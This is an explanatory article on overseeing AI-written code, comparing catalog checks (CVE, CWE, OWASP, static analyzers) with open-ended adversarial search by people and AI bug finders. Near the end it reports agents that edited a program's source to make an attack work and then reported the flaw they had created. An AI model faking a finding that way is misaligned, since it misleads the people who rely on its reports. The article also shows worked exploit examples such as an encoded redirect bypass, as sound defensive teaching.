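# Known-pattern checklists and open-ended search in overseeing AI-produced work

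## What catalog checks and open-ended search are

Code and other work that AI systems produce often contains flaws, or ways it fails to do what it should. There are two main ways to look for them. In a catalog check, a reviewer or a tool compares the work with a maintained list of known kinds of flaw. In an open-ended search, the reviewer has no fixed list, and instead forms ideas about how the work could break and tests them. (A third approach, formal proof, establishes mathematically that a program has some stated property.) Catalog checks and open-ended search both developed in software security, and both now matter to scalable oversight, the field that develops methods for judging AI work that people cannot fully check unaided.

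### One program, two reviews

The function below belongs to an imaginary web shop. It pays a customer back for an order.

```python
def refund(customer, order_id, amount):
    order = db.find("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = '" + order_id + "'")
    if order.owner != customer:
        raise Error("not your order")
    if amount <= 0 or amount > order.price:
        raise Error("invalid amount")
    bank.send(order.card, amount)
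```

The second line looks up the order in the shop's database. The function then rejects the request if the order belongs to someone else, or if the amount is zero, negative or more than the order's price. Otherwise it sends the money.

One reviewer checks the code against a list of common security flaws. The code contains no password and checks who owns the order, but its second line pastes text from the user into a database command. A customer who types a fragment of database language instead of an order number can therefore change what the database does. This is SQL injection, one of the best-known flaws in web software. The reviewer reports it, finishes the list and stops.

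Another reviewer tries to take money from the shop. She buys something for $40, gets a $40 refund, and then sends the same refund request again. She still owns the order and the amount is still no more than the price, so the function sends her another $40. Nothing has crashed, and every line does what its author meant it to do. But the program has broken an unwritten rule that the refunds on an order must never add up to more than the customer paid. A rule that a program must always obey is called an invariant, and a flaw that breaks one without a crash or any other general warning sign is called a logic flaw.

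This doesn't make her the better reviewer, because she focused on the money and may never have typed anything odd into the order number. Hermann, Peldszus and Berger (2026), in *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities*, similarly note that human testers who simulate attacks can find complex flaws and still overlook simple ones that an automated tool would catch every time.

### CVE, CWE and the OWASP Top 10

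Three catalogs come up constantly in this field, and they list different things.

CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a register of individual vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that an attacker can use. Each CVE number identifies one vulnerability in a particular product. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), approved organizations assign the numbers, each within an agreed scope. Many are software makers that number the flaws in their own products; others are open-source projects, researchers and national response teams. There were more than 400 approved organizations in 2024, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA*. MITRE, an American nonprofit, runs the program's secretariat and assigns numbers as a last resort. The person who found a flaw can apply to MITRE directly if the supplier can't assign numbers itself and won't request one,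 or if nobody can reach the supplier.

The CVE rules define a vulnerability to include conditions that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". Under that wording, the double refund could count even though the shop never wrote down its refund rule.

The register is growing fast. Epoch AI's running dataset, *Cyber vulnerabilities*, has 17,223 new records for November 2026, up from 3,009 for November 2025. Its monthly figures add up to about 109,000 for 2026 through December 5, more than twice the total for all of 2025. Josh Bressers of the security firm VulnCheck thinks AI-assisted searching accounts for most of what the firm is seeing (Cornelißen 2026, *100.000 CVEs*). The counts are a noisy measure of how many flaws exist because they also depend on who reports what. The Linux project, for example, began assigning its own CVE numbers in February 2024 and then issued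 them for thousands of bug fixes.

CWE, the Common Weakness Enumeration, lists kinds of flaws. SQL injection, for example, is CWE-89 in any product. MITRE's *History* traces the list to 1999, when the team behind CVE began sorting its records into rough groups. Those groups were too coarse to describe what code-checking tools could do. According to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026), Version 5.0 came out on October 28, 2026, with 956 weaknesses. It added 16 and retired three. The full total of 1,477 entries also counts the groupings and views that organize the weaknesses.

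One of the 16, CWE-1461, shows how an entry gets added. It describes chip designs that behave one way in simulation and another way once software has turned them into circuits. A working group of 26 people from chip makers, universities, government and elsewhere argued over its scope, its examples and its relation to existing entries. AI helped with some of the drafting. Engineers had to recognize the problem before anyone could write the entry.

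The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit, publishes a much shorter list, the OWASP Top 10, every few years for people who build web applications. The current edition, the eighth, is *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025). It starts with broken access control, followed by misconfiguration, supply chain failures, cryptographic failures, injection, insecure design, authentication failures, integrity failures, poor logging and alerting, and the mishandling of exceptional conditions. The ten categories contain 248 CWEs in total.

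To choose them, OWASP ranked 12 candidate categories using test results it collected on more than 2.8 million applications. It took only eight of the ten from that ranking and chose the other two through a survey of practitioners, because the data mostly reflects what the industry can already test for automatically. OWASP says new testing methods take weeks to years to reach the tools. Supply chain failures, in which the problem comes from a third-party component, had the fewest occurrences in the data but the highest average scores for ease of attack and for damage.

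A category can also be too broad to guide a reviewer. NVISO's *OWASP Top 10 2025* (2026), a penetration tester's commentary, points out that half of the categories now cover more than 30 CWEs each, and that OWASP presents the list mainly to raise awareness. The double refund would fit under "insecure design", but a reviewer couldn't tell from that label alone that they should ask for the refund twice.

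### How the checking works

A static analyzer examines code without running it and reports places that match its rules. The most common technique among the security analyzers that Hermann and colleagues surveyed is to follow data from a source, such as something a user types, to a sink, such as a database command. If nothing cleans the data along the way, the tool raises a warning. It would find the injection in the refund function this way, because `order_id` goes straight from the customer into the query. The double refund involves no such path, so the analyzer would miss it unless somebody first wrote a rule about what refunds may add up to. Users can't easily add such a rule to most of these tools, because 240 of the 246 analyzers in the survey have their checks built into their own source code.

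Fuzzing runs a program on many generated inputs and checks for failures. A fuzzer that enters random text in `order_id` will eventually include a quotation mark, which breaks the database query and produces an error. The same fuzzer might well request the same refund twice, but it would record two successful payments and report no failure.

In that case the fuzzer lacks an oracle, a way to tell whether an observed behavior is a failure. A crash is a convenient oracle because it works for almost any program. Detecting a logic flaw takes a purpose-built oracle, such as a line of code that stops the test when the refunds on an order exceed its price. With that line in place, the fuzzer would easily catch the double refund.

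In *SPLASH*, Rahman, Akil and colleagues (2026) used oracles of this kind to study AI-written code. One of their examples is password storage. A careful program adds random text, called a salt, to each password before scrambling it, so that two people with the same password don't get the same stored value. A model may leave the salt out, and the program will still run and pass its ordinary tests. The matching security test scrambles one password twice and accepts any method that gives two different results. Rahman and colleagues say that ordinary projects have no such tests, because someone who already knows the vulnerability has to write them for each task.

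In a penetration test, people attack a running system much as a criminal would, usually with some tools. They use their own judgment to decide what counts as a failure, so they can recognize one that nobody described in advance. The work is slow and expensive, and the result depends on who does it.

An AI reviewer is a language model that reads code and reports problems. A user can give it a list and ask about each entry in turn, or ask for an open-ended review. In one of their prompts, Rahman and colleagues asked for a review "as an attacker would", without naming any kind of flaw.

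### Three senses of "known"

People often ask what share of flaws a catalog catches. The answer depends heavily on what they mean by it.

Suppose a program contains ten flaws, each of a different kind. Nine are of kinds that appear in CWE, and the team's static analyzer has rules for six of those nine. It reports four of the six and misses the other two because the data takes a route that the tool can't follow. One could then say that the catalog covers 90% of the flaws (those of a *known class*), 60% (those *covered by a rule*), or 40% (those the tool actually *flagged*).

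Only the last figure is a detection rate, the share of the flaws present that a method reports, which many papers call recall. If the analyzer made six reports and two of them pointed at code with nothing wrong with it, those two would be false alarms. The detection rate would still be four out of ten, but a third of the tool's reports would waste the time of whoever checked them. The detection rate is easy to calculate here only because the example fixes the number of flaws at ten, whereas nobody knows the total in real software.

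The known-class figure is the least demanding of the three, partly because a broad enough class will hold nearly anything. People also tend to assign a class only after finding the flaw, as they do with CWE labels. Of the nearly 220,000 CVE records that OWASP used, about 175,000, or roughly 80%, had such a label, but a missing label may only mean that nobody filed the record properly. Existing labels can also be vague or wrong. MITRE's *2025 methodology* (2025) explains that MITRE selected 24% of the records in its dataset for label review while preparing its 2025 list of the most dangerous weaknesses, and used a language model to suggest more precise labels.

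The best overview of the middle sense is the survey by Hermann and colleagues, who reviewed research papers published up to the end of 2024 and found 246 static analyzers for security. Together, these can detect 161 CWEs, about 17% of the 956 weaknesses now on the list. The average analyzer detects 2.75 CWEs. Many target the same few weaknesses: 44 check for injection and 40 for buffer overflows, where a program reads or writes outside the memory set aside for it. Insecure design, misconfiguration and supply chain risks get little attention, although all three are in the OWASP Top 10.

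The 17% may understate the tools' coverage. Some of the 956 weaknesses belong to hardware, which no one would expect these tools to check. CWE entries also nest inside one another, so a rule for a broad entry may cover several narrow ones. And 161 is probably too low as an estimate of what the whole industry has rules for, because the survey covers tools from academic papers. OWASP's contributors, who include several companies that sell testing tools, supplied data on 589 CWEs, though some of that came from manual testing. The 161 also counts kinds of weakness, some far more common than others, so it doesn't directly measure what share of actual flaws the tools would find.

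Coverage in the first sense can far exceed coverage in the last. Rahman and colleagues collected 899 programming tasks, each with a CWE label and a security test, and had 12 models write programs for them. Since every task has a label by design, the catalog covers all of them in the known-class sense. Yet common static analyzers reported a matching problem in only 15% of the programs that worked but failed their security test, and in 12% of the secure programs. If there were equal numbers of secure and insecure programs, 12 of every 27 warnings would be false alarms, and a warning would be very weak evidence of a flaw. Rahman and colleagues attribute the misses largely to the nature of the flaws. Most are omissions, like the missing salt, and these often leave a rule with nothing to match.

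### Why volume matters

A team could run every check it had on a small amount of AI-written code, but models now produce so much that cost starts to determine which checks happen at all. Running a static analyzer on one more program costs almost nothing, while a penetration test takes skilled people's time for each system. AI reviewers fall in between, much nearer the cheap end. Rahman and colleagues paid about $7.30 per thousand programs to have OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol look for vulnerable lines, although these were short programs and probing a large system would cost far more.

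A gap in the catalog also matters more when a model repeats the same mistake across many programs. Of the 38,774 working programs in the *SPLASH* study, 14,495 were insecure. For 86% of those, every other working program that the same model had written for the same task, at the same randomness setting, was insecure too, so the models were mostly repeating their mistakes. If a catalog has no entry for such a mistake, or the tool has no rule that catches it, the same flaw can get through each time someone makes a similar request. Once someone finds the flaw and writes a rule that works, the rule can catch the copies with almost no extra work.

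## The case for checking against a catalog

The main argument for catalogs is that programmers keep making the same mistakes. The standard example is SQL injection, the flaw in the second line of the refund function. In their *Secure by Design Alert* (2024), the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI complained that software makers were still shipping products with this flaw, although it had been widely documented for two decades and effective remedies existed. Attackers had just used SQL injection to break into the systems of organizations using a file transfer program.

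A year later, SQL injection was still near the top of MITRE's list of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses, which draws on 39,080 CVE records. It ranked second, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses of 2025 Revealed* (2025), behind cross-site scripting, in which a website shows one visitor's text to another visitor, whose browser runs it as code. In both flaws, a program passes a stranger's text to software that runs it as commands.

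MITRE's *Twenty Years of Community-Developed Cybersecurity Weakness Knowledge* (2026) presents CWE as a way to learn from this repetition. A company that sorts its past flaws by CWE number might learn that a third of them were injections, and then forbid its programmers to build database commands by pasting text together. Zorz (2026) reports in *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* that CISA wants software makers to go further and remove recurring weaknesses at the source, so that the burden falls on them rather than on the people defending the finished product. A class of flaw needs a name or definition before anyone can plan to remove it.

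### Following data from source to sink

Once a flaw is defined, someone can write a rule for it. The injection in the refund function shows how an analyzer applies such a rule. Here is the function again, with the query on its own line and the code that receives the customer's request included.

```python
order_id = request.form["order_id"]
query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = '" + order_id + "'"
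order = db.find(query)
```

The analyzer first converts the program into a form it can search. CodeQL, an analyzer free to use on open-source code, stores the program as a database, and its rules are queries on that database, as Shen, Yuan and colleagues explain in *Finding 709 Defects in 258 Projects*.

A rule for SQL injection lists sources of untrusted input. `request.form` is on the list, so the analyzer marks `order_id` as untrusted. Joining untrusted text to trusted text gives untrusted text, so the analyzer marks `query` too. It can often follow a value through function calls, so the source and the dangerous line may be in different files.

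Along the way, the analyzer looks for sanitizers, which are operations that make the data safe. If the program had converted `order_id` to a whole number, the result could not contain database commands, and the analyzer would stop following it. Here there is no sanitizer, so the marked value reaches `db.find`, which is on the rule's list of sinks. The analyzer then reports the flaw and the path the data took.

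The usual fix is `db.find("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = ?", order_id)`. The database then receives the command and the value separately, so it never reads the value as part of the command. The analyzer no longer raises a warning, because the rule treats only the command text as dangerous.

The analyzer's mistakes come mostly from its lists and from gaps in the path it traces. If the shop has its own function for cleaning order numbers and the rule doesn't include it, the analyzer will raise a false alarm. If someone lists that function as a sanitizer but it lets quotation marks through, the analyzer will miss a real flaw. It may also lose track of a value that the program saves to a file and reads back later.

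Even so, this kind of check has advantages that a human reviewer can't offer. The same rules applied to the same code give the same result every time. A programmer who doubts a report can read the path and check whether the data actually follows it. Anyone who doubts the rule can read that too, at least in an open tool such as CodeQL.

These properties also make the check enforceable. A buyer can contractually require the supplier to resolve every CWE-89 report from a named analyzer with a named set of rules, and either side can run the tool to see whether the supplier has complied. A regulator could require the same of a whole industry. A promise to look carefully for any way the program might fail is much harder to enforce, because nobody can say when the supplier has kept it.

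### What attackers use

A catalog would help little if attackers mostly exploited new kinds of flaw. The best evidence on this comes from Google's reviews of zero-days, flaws that attackers exploited before a fix was available. Zero-days are expensive and attackers use them against well-defended targets, so if new kinds of flaw were common anywhere, we would expect to find them among zero-days.

Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for zero-days, counted 58 that came to light in 2021. Stone (2022), in *A Year in Review of 0-days Used In-the-Wild in 2021*, found only two of them novel, both part of FORCEDENTRY, an attack on iPhones. One was an integer overflow, a well-known error in which a number grows too large for the space that holds it, and was novel only in how the attackers exploited it. The other broke out of the phone's protective sandbox using only logic flaws.

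Thirty-nine of the 58 involved memory corruption, which has been a standard way to break into software for decades. Seventeen of those 39 were use-after-free flaws, in which a program keeps using a piece of memory after freeing it.

Some zero-days closely resemble a particular earlier flaw, beyond belonging to the same known class. Stone's *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* counts six of these variants among that year's 24 zero-days, or 25%. One was in the Windows component that lets older programs print. In 2019, attackers had found that a message of type 0x75 let them control the source, destination and size of a memory copy inside that component. The 2020 flaw was essentially the same, but with a message of type 0x6D.

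The share was higher in 2022. By mid-June, Stone (2022) had counted at least nine variants among 18 zero-days. *The ups and downs of 0-days* (Stone, 2023) reports 17 out of 41 for the full year. More than a fifth of the year's zero-days were variants of zero-days that attackers had used in 2020 or 2021.

Google's more recent reviews don't give a comparable share, but the kinds of flaw are much the same. In 2024 the most common were use-after-free, command injection and cross-site scripting, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counted 90 zero-days in 2025 and describes them as showing "known, yet prolific, problems". Memory safety problems made up roughly 35%, and SQL and command injection were common in companies' web-facing equipment.

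The latest figures show attackers relying even more on known flaws. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, reports that Google recorded 141 exploited vulnerabilities from January to August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Zero-days rose from an average of eight a month to 11, but Google's researchers think most of the growth came from n-days, flaws that already had a public fix. The CVE register identifies each of these flaws, so a defender can find them by checking installed software versions against it.

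One case in Google's data shows how long an old class of flaw can stay worth checking for. The flaw, a command injection in BeyondTrust's remote access software, had the same form as the refund flaw except that the sink was the operating system. An AI research agent discovered it, and attackers were exploiting it within four days of disclosure.

### CodeQL on 258 projects

Repeated flaws are worth checking for partly because many projects don't already run the tools that would catch the easy ones. Shen and colleagues examined 258 popular open-source projects for embedded software, the kind that runs inside devices such as medical equipment and cars. They found that only ten ran a serious analyzer as part of their automatic checks, and seven of those used an outdated version. A hand check of 20 other projects found two that the count had missed, so the true number is probably somewhat higher.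 By the same measure, 19% of 5,000 leading open-source projects outside the embedded field used such a tool.

Of 25 developers who answered a survey, 20 said they used static analysis, but most of them meant compiler warnings. In a test on small examples of security flaws, those warnings caught about a fifth of the types of flaw.

Shen and colleagues then ran CodeQL themselves. Its automatic setup failed on most of the projects, so they wrote setup instructions by hand, which took 45 to 60 minutes each, and got CodeQL to work on 156 projects. They checked the results for 151 and found 709 true defects in 97 of them. They classified 535 of the defects as likely security vulnerabilities.

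The defects were repetitive, and two rules found 205 of the 535. One looks for places where a program doesn't check for an empty result that it checks for elsewhere, and the other looks for programs that use input without checking that any arrived. Another rule found a loop in MicroPython, a version of Python for small devices, that read a character from memory before checking whether the position was in range, so it could read one byte too far. Swapping the two conditions would put the check first.

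To measure false alarms, two analysts spent a month sorting 1,577 reports from 123 projects. They judged 538 of the reports (34%) to be false. A fifth of the rules caused more than 60% of the false alarms, while about 60% of the rules caused none, so a team could switch off the worst rules and lose relatively little. Scanning takes almost no effort, but someone still has to read the reports, which took these two analysts a month.

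A team that used CodeQL's standard settings would probably have seen more false alarms. Shen and colleagues dropped nine queries that didn't suit embedded software and rewrote three others after looking at early results. They also left five projects out of the defect count because those projects produced too many reports to review.

A "true" report meant only that the code contained what the rule was written to find. Nobody tested whether an attacker could exploit each of the 535 likely vulnerabilities, and the projects issued CVE numbers for just two. But the developers confirmed 376 of the 586 defects that the team disclosed, mostly by accepting a repair.

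So a cheap tool could still find many flaws in projects with many users, and most of the projects' developers had never run it. The study counted only what CodeQL reported, so it can't show how much the tool missed. In a preliminary trial on Juliet, a standard collection of test programs with planted flaws, CodeQL reported 12% of the flaws. That figure may not reflect its performance on real vulnerabilities, for which there is better evidence.

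### Familiar flaws that a tool can miss

Google's figures support analyzers less strongly than they seem to. Stone calls a flaw familiar by comparing it with past flaws after an expert has analyzed it. An analyzer has to detect the flaw before then, in millions of lines of code, using its existing rules. Use-after-free is one of the best-known classes in any catalog, but finding an instance can require working out the order in which distant parts of a browser will release and reuse the same memory.

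Many of the variants also came from bad repairs. Between 2018 and 2020, one group of attackers used four closely related flaws in Internet Explorer's old JavaScript engine. Microsoft's repair for one of them didn't work at all, and the original demonstration of the attack still ran after the update. In another case, a bug in the engine behind Apple's Safari browser was fixed in 2013 and came back in 2016. The makers already knew about these flaws but needed complete repairs and tests that would fail if a flaw came back, which are Stone's main recommendations. The figures strongly support learning from old flaws, but much of that learning happens outside an analyzer.

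Detection may also distort the record. Stone asks whether defenders keep seeing the same patterns because those are the ones they know how to detect. She attributes most of the jump from 25 zero-days in 2020 to 58 in 2021 to better detection and disclosure, and Google later raised the 2021 figure to 69. From mid-2014 through 2021, the list has only two zero-days in messaging apps and none in cloud services or in the chips that connect phones to the network, though all of these are likely targets.

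This bias would have to be very large for novel zero-days to have been as common as familiar ones in 2021. Defenders found 56 familiar zero-days and two novel ones. If those 56 were all the familiar ones attackers used, attackers must also have used 56 novel ones, and defenders must have missed 54 of them. If defenders missed some familiar ones too, they must have missed even more novel ones. It seems unlikely that detection was that lopsided, so familiar flaws were probably the majority. But the true share of novel ones could easily have been several times the recorded 3%.

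Logic flaws are the most likely to be missing. Charrier and colleagues note that they are harder for software makers to detect because the software is behaving as designed. The Next Web describes a 2026 case in which a criminal group planned to exploit such a flaw on a large scale. The program enforced its login rules but had a built-in exception that contradicted them. No data went anywhere it shouldn't and nothing crashed, so ordinary scanners had nothing to detect.

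The flaws that AI systems discover are another reason not to rely on past attacks as a guide. Securin's *Don't Judge an AI-Discovered CVE by Its Category* compares them with the 2026 vulnerabilities that attackers had weaponized. Injection flaws made up 24.3% of the weaponized group but 3.8% of the AI-discovered group, where memory corruption accounted for 57.7%. Securin, which sells security services, warns against looking only for the classes that attackers have favored before. But memory corruption has been in the catalogs from the start, so the comparison supports using more of the catalog rather than abandoning it.

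### Turning finds into rules

A catalog can grow, which is a good reply to the objection that it covers only what people already know. Anyone who finds a new flaw, by any method, can describe its pattern and search for it everywhere else. Security researchers call this variant analysis. Stone recommends it after every zero-day, so that attackers have to start from scratch each time instead of making a small change to something that worked.

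Some developers want this kind of check without prompting. When Shen and colleagues reported a defect to a project owned by Amazon's cloud division, a developer asked how they had found it, "hoping we can duplicate your method of discovery" in an automatic check. Thirty-seven projects later added the team's CodeQL setup to their own checks. CodeQL suits this purpose because people can edit its queries, which most of the analyzers in Hermann and colleagues' survey don't allow. One of the three queries Shen and colleagues rewrote is now part of the standard tool, so other projects benefit too.

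Whoever writes a new rule has to choose between a narrow description of the flaw, which finds little more than exact copies, and a broad one, which produces more false alarms. For example, a rule written after the 2019 attack on the Windows printing component could have looked for messages of type 0x75, but it would have missed the 2020 variant. A rule that treated any incoming message as a source and the memory copy as a sink would have matched both, and probably some harmless code as well.

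The double refund is harder to turn into a rule. The shop could have its analyzer report any function that calls `bank.send` without first looking up how much it has already refunded. This would catch the same mistake in the code for partial refunds or canceled subscriptions, but it would also flag the function that pays the shop's suppliers, where the mistake can't occur. The rule would be useless to another shop, whose payment function has a different name and whose refunds follow different rules. Rules about what a business owes its customers rarely carry over to other programs, whereas a rule for SQL injection works in millions of them because they use a small number of database libraries in much the same way.

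Speed also matters, because attackers do their own variant analysis. Google's researchers think attackers may now be using AI to study patches and turn the flaws they reveal into working attacks. Netlas' *When Patches Fail* (2025) describes how Microsoft patched two flaws in its SharePoint software on July 8, 2025, and by July 18 attackers were using variants that bypassed the patches. A defender who needed a month to write and test a rule would have been too late.

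The reply is stronger for AI-written code, because many of the same mistakes recur in it, as long as nobody has trained the model to write flawed code that the rule doesn't detect. But somebody still has to find the first instance of each mistake without a rule.

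## The case for open-ended adversarial search

People who favor open-ended search think that the flaws no rule describes are often the worst. A program's makers count on it to guarantee, for example, that customers can see only their own orders. A serious flaw can appear wherever the code seems to provide such a guarantee but doesn't. OpenAI's *Why Codex Security Doesn’t Include a SAST Report* (2026), which explains the design of the company's AI bug finder, argues that the hardest vulnerabilities usually come from a security check that doesn't establish what the rest of the system assumes, rather than from where data travels. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines logic flaws as a gap between what the code does and what its specification or security model requires.

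These guarantees differ from one system to the next. No general catalog will contain the web shop's refund rule, so on this view a reviewer has to first work out what each system should guarantee, and then try to make the system violate it.

### A check that comes too early

OpenAI's example is a web application that receives an address, compares it with an allowlist and then decodes it. The imaginary shop might do this when it returns customers to the page they were on before logging in.

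```python
url = request.json["redirect_url"]
if not re.match(r"https://[^/?#\\]+\.shop\.example/", url):
    raise Error("address not allowed")
redirect(unquote(url))
```

The allowlist is the pattern in the second line. It accepts an address if the part between `https://` and the next slash ends in `.shop.example`. That part names the website, so `https://www.shop.example/cart` passes and `https://evil.example/` doesn't. Web addresses often contain codes in place of special characters, such as `%2F` for a slash. The last line decodes these with `unquote` and sends the customer's browser to the resulting address.

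Suppose an attacker sends a customer a link to the shop's real login page, with this return address attached:

`https://evil.example%2F.shop.example/`

When the program checks the address, the first slash after `https://` comes right after `.shop.example`, so the pattern accepts it. The program then decodes the address to `https://evil.example/.shop.example/`, where the website is `evil.example` and `.shop.example` is a folder on it. After logging in at the real shop, the customer lands on the attacker's page, which might be a copy of the login page that prompts for the password again.

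The shop can fix this by decoding the address first and checking the result, as long as nothing decodes it again afterward.

A static analyzer can easily trace the path here. The address comes from the request, goes through the check and the decoder, and reaches `redirect`, a known sink. But if the analyzer's rule counts an allowlist check as a sanitizer, the analyzer stops following the address at the check and reports nothing. If the rule doesn't count it, the analyzer reports this code but also reports the repaired version, because the address still travels from the request to `redirect`.

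A rule that reports any decoding after a check would catch this flaw, which belongs to a known class (CWE-180), but it would also flag some safe code. If the pattern rejected percent signs before the first slash as well, the program could check, decode and redirect in the same order without harm. To tell the two versions apart, a tool has to work out which addresses the pattern accepts and what each one becomes after decoding.

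OpenAI cites a real example of this mistake, a vulnerability in the web framework Express (CVE-2024-29041). Malformed addresses could get past common allowlists because of how Express encoded them before something else interpreted them.

### How an AI bug finder works

An AI bug finder is a language model that can run programs and act on the results. Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic use a simple setup. They put a program and its source code in an environment cut off from the internet, and give the model a one-paragraph request to find a security vulnerability. The model reads the code, guesses where it might fail and runs the program to test the guess. It repeats this until it gives up or can report a flaw with a working demonstration. To keep many copies from all finding the same flaw, the model first ranks the files by how likely they are to contain something interesting, and the copies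 then run at once, each starting from a different file. At the end, another copy reads each report and judges whether the flaw is real and important.

Some teams spell out the steps in more detail. Baxevanis (2026), in *The triage is the product*, describes how the Ethereum Foundation uses AI agents to search the software behind the Ethereum blockchain. An agent has to turn each suspicion into a short record. For the double refund, the record might look like this:

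```
target:      the refund function, open to any logged-in customer
invariant:   refunds on an order never exceed what the customer paid
mechanism:   nothing records past refunds, so a repeated request passes
success:     two $40 payments on one $40 order
reproducer:  a test that sends the same request twice to the real code
dedup:       refund, repeated request
```

A static analyzer has no equivalent of the second line. The agent has to infer the unwritten refund rule from the names in the code, any documentation and general knowledge of how shops work. Once the agent has stated the rule, the fourth line can serve as an oracle. The agent writes and runs the test, and drops the suspicion if the shop doesn't pay twice. The last line is a label that keeps two agents from investigating the same flaw.

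OpenAI deliberately doesn't start its agent from an analyzer's report. The agent can also cut out a small piece of a program and fuzz it alone, or translate a question into constraints for a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying all of them. For the redirect, the question would be whether any address matches the pattern and names a different website after decoding.

Agents are weaker on longer sequences of actions. Baxevanis finds that a single session is bad at finding flaws in which every step is valid and only the order is wrong, and he calls these the most expensive flaws. His team has agents suggest promising sequences, and a separate test system runs them. The double refund takes only two requests, so an agent has a fair chance of spotting it. An agent would be more likely to miss a flaw that needed a partial refund, a canceled subscription and a change of payment card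 in a particular order.

### What the search found in Firefox

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had experimented for several years with language models that read its code, but false alarms made them impractical at scale. In 2026 it built a system on top of its fuzzing infrastructure in which each agent searches one file and has to build a test that demonstrates any flaw it finds. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that the company shipped 423 security fixes in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

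Mozilla credits 271 of the fixes, all in Firefox 150, to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. Outsiders reported another 41 of the flaws. Mozilla's staff found the remaining 111, about a third of them with the same model, a third with other models and a third with other techniques such as fuzzing. In total, AI models found roughly 345 of the 423 flaws, or about four in five.

Of the 271 flaws, Mozilla rated 180 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. A high rating means that ordinary behavior, such as visiting a web page, can trigger the flaw. Mozilla bases the rating on symptoms such as a use-after-free, so a flaw can be rated high even if nobody has built an attack. An attacker would usually need several flaws to take over Firefox, because it runs each website inside a sandbox.

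Some of the flaws were old. One, in a rarely noticed part of web forms, had been there for 15 years, and another, in a system for converting documents, for 20. A third involved tables. A web page can specify how many rows a cell should cover, and Firefox limits that number. But a value of zero, which tells Firefox to extend the cell over all the remaining rows in its part of the table, got around the limit. If the table had more than 65,535 rows, the count no longer fit in the space Firefox had set aside for it. Fuzzers missed this for years, probably because generated pages rarely combine that zero with so many rows. A reader of the code who notices that zero escapes the limit can build such a table on purpose.

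Carlini and colleagues found a similar flaw in FFmpeg, which most major video services rely on. FFmpeg numbers the slices of each video frame and uses the number 65,535 to mark places that belong to no slice. A frame could have enough slices that a real one got that number. The program would then treat an empty place as part of the picture and write outside its memory. The underlying mistake dates from 2003 and became a vulnerability in 2010. Every fuzzer and reviewer since then had missed it. Carlini and colleagues think it would be hard to exploit.

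These results are better evidence that the method works than that the worst flaws lie outside the catalogs. Most of the 12 sample reports Mozilla published involve memory corruption, which the catalogs cover. An exception is a flaw that let a hijacked website process send any image to the browser's privileged main process for decoding. To find it, the agent had to work out which parts of Firefox should trust which others.

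The jump to 423 also reflects a great deal of human effort. More than 100 people contributed code, and others sorted reports and tested repairs.

### The PHP flaws

A discovery in the programming language PHP fits the theory better. PHP runs on nearly 70% of websites, according to Sabin (2026), in *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code*. On October 21, 2026, its maintainers fixed two vulnerabilities, known as PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker take over a web server without a password. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* reports that the security firm Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical flaw in PHP, and that another firm, Wiz, independently discovered both PHP2Shell vulnerabilities.

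The two flaws break the same invariant, which Bergmann (2026) wrote down afterward in *The wrong crash*. PHP handles requests one after another, giving each some memory and taking it back at the end. The invariant is that once a request is over, nothing that outlives it should still point into that memory. In one flaw, PHP runs out of memory and abandons a request partway through, and the cleanup code later reads whatever was half built. In the other, some of PHP's global variables still point into the old memory, and the program uses them before the next request has reset them.

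The PHP project had more than 20,000 test files, a fuzzer, and regular test runs under AddressSanitizer, a tool that detects memory errors as a program runs. Bergmann explains why they all missed the problem. The fuzzer sent only one request per test, but a leftover pointer does no harm until a second request arrives. Memory also had to run out at one particular moment, which rarely happens by chance. The AddressSanitizer runs used a debug build, a developer version that shuts down differently from the one on real servers. Those runs didn't free all of the old memory, so the tool had no error to detect.

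Calif's search was only partly open-ended. It started from an old flaw, which makes it close to variant analysis. *A tale of two PHP remote vulnerabilities* traces the idea to 2004, when Stefan Esser, who now works with the Calif team, found the first attack that relied on PHP's memory limit. Someone reported a related bug in 2020, and a professional audit rediscovered it in 2024, but it stayed unfixed because nobody proved that an attacker could use it. In August 2026, Calif found a way to exploit it within days by asking questions based on Esser's work. The team hadn't expected to find anything critical, because others had already searched PHP extensively with AI, but many of those broad searches had missed the flaw.

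Once Bergmann had stated the invariant, he could write a program to check it. Just before PHP releases a request's memory, the program records which parts are still in use, then scans the surviving memory for pointers into those parts. He also made PHP run out of memory at moments he chose. He first confirmed that the check could distinguish vulnerable versions of PHP from repaired ones. Two weeks after the October fixes, the check helped him find another critical flaw, this one in the time zone code, with a severity score of 9.2 out of 10. The flaw is a use-after-free, a familiar class, but the invariant that exposed it was specific to how PHP handles requests.

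### Sorting real flaws from false alarms

Open-ended search produces many wrong reports. Mozilla says that until a few months before its project, open-source developers mostly knew AI-written security reports as "unwanted slop" that took almost no effort to produce but a lot to answer. Baxevanis says that even in a well-run search, most candidates are wrong, duplicates or out of scope, and that his team put far more work into sorting them than finding them.

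The usual remedy is to demand a demonstration that other people can run. *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2025) gives an example for SQL injection. The agent has to supply one request that makes the database pause for one second and another that makes it pause for five. The team's own software then sends both and measures the difference.

An agent can also produce a demonstration that proves nothing. *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026), by the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, describes agents that edited a program's source code to make their attack work and then reported the flaw they had created. Cloudflare now runs every test on the original code and treats a finding without a working test as fake. An agent must also say who the attacker is and what boundary the attack crosses, and a separate agent tries to disprove the finding. Baxevanis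 warns of tests that pass a function a value no real attacker could send it, because earlier code would reject that value.

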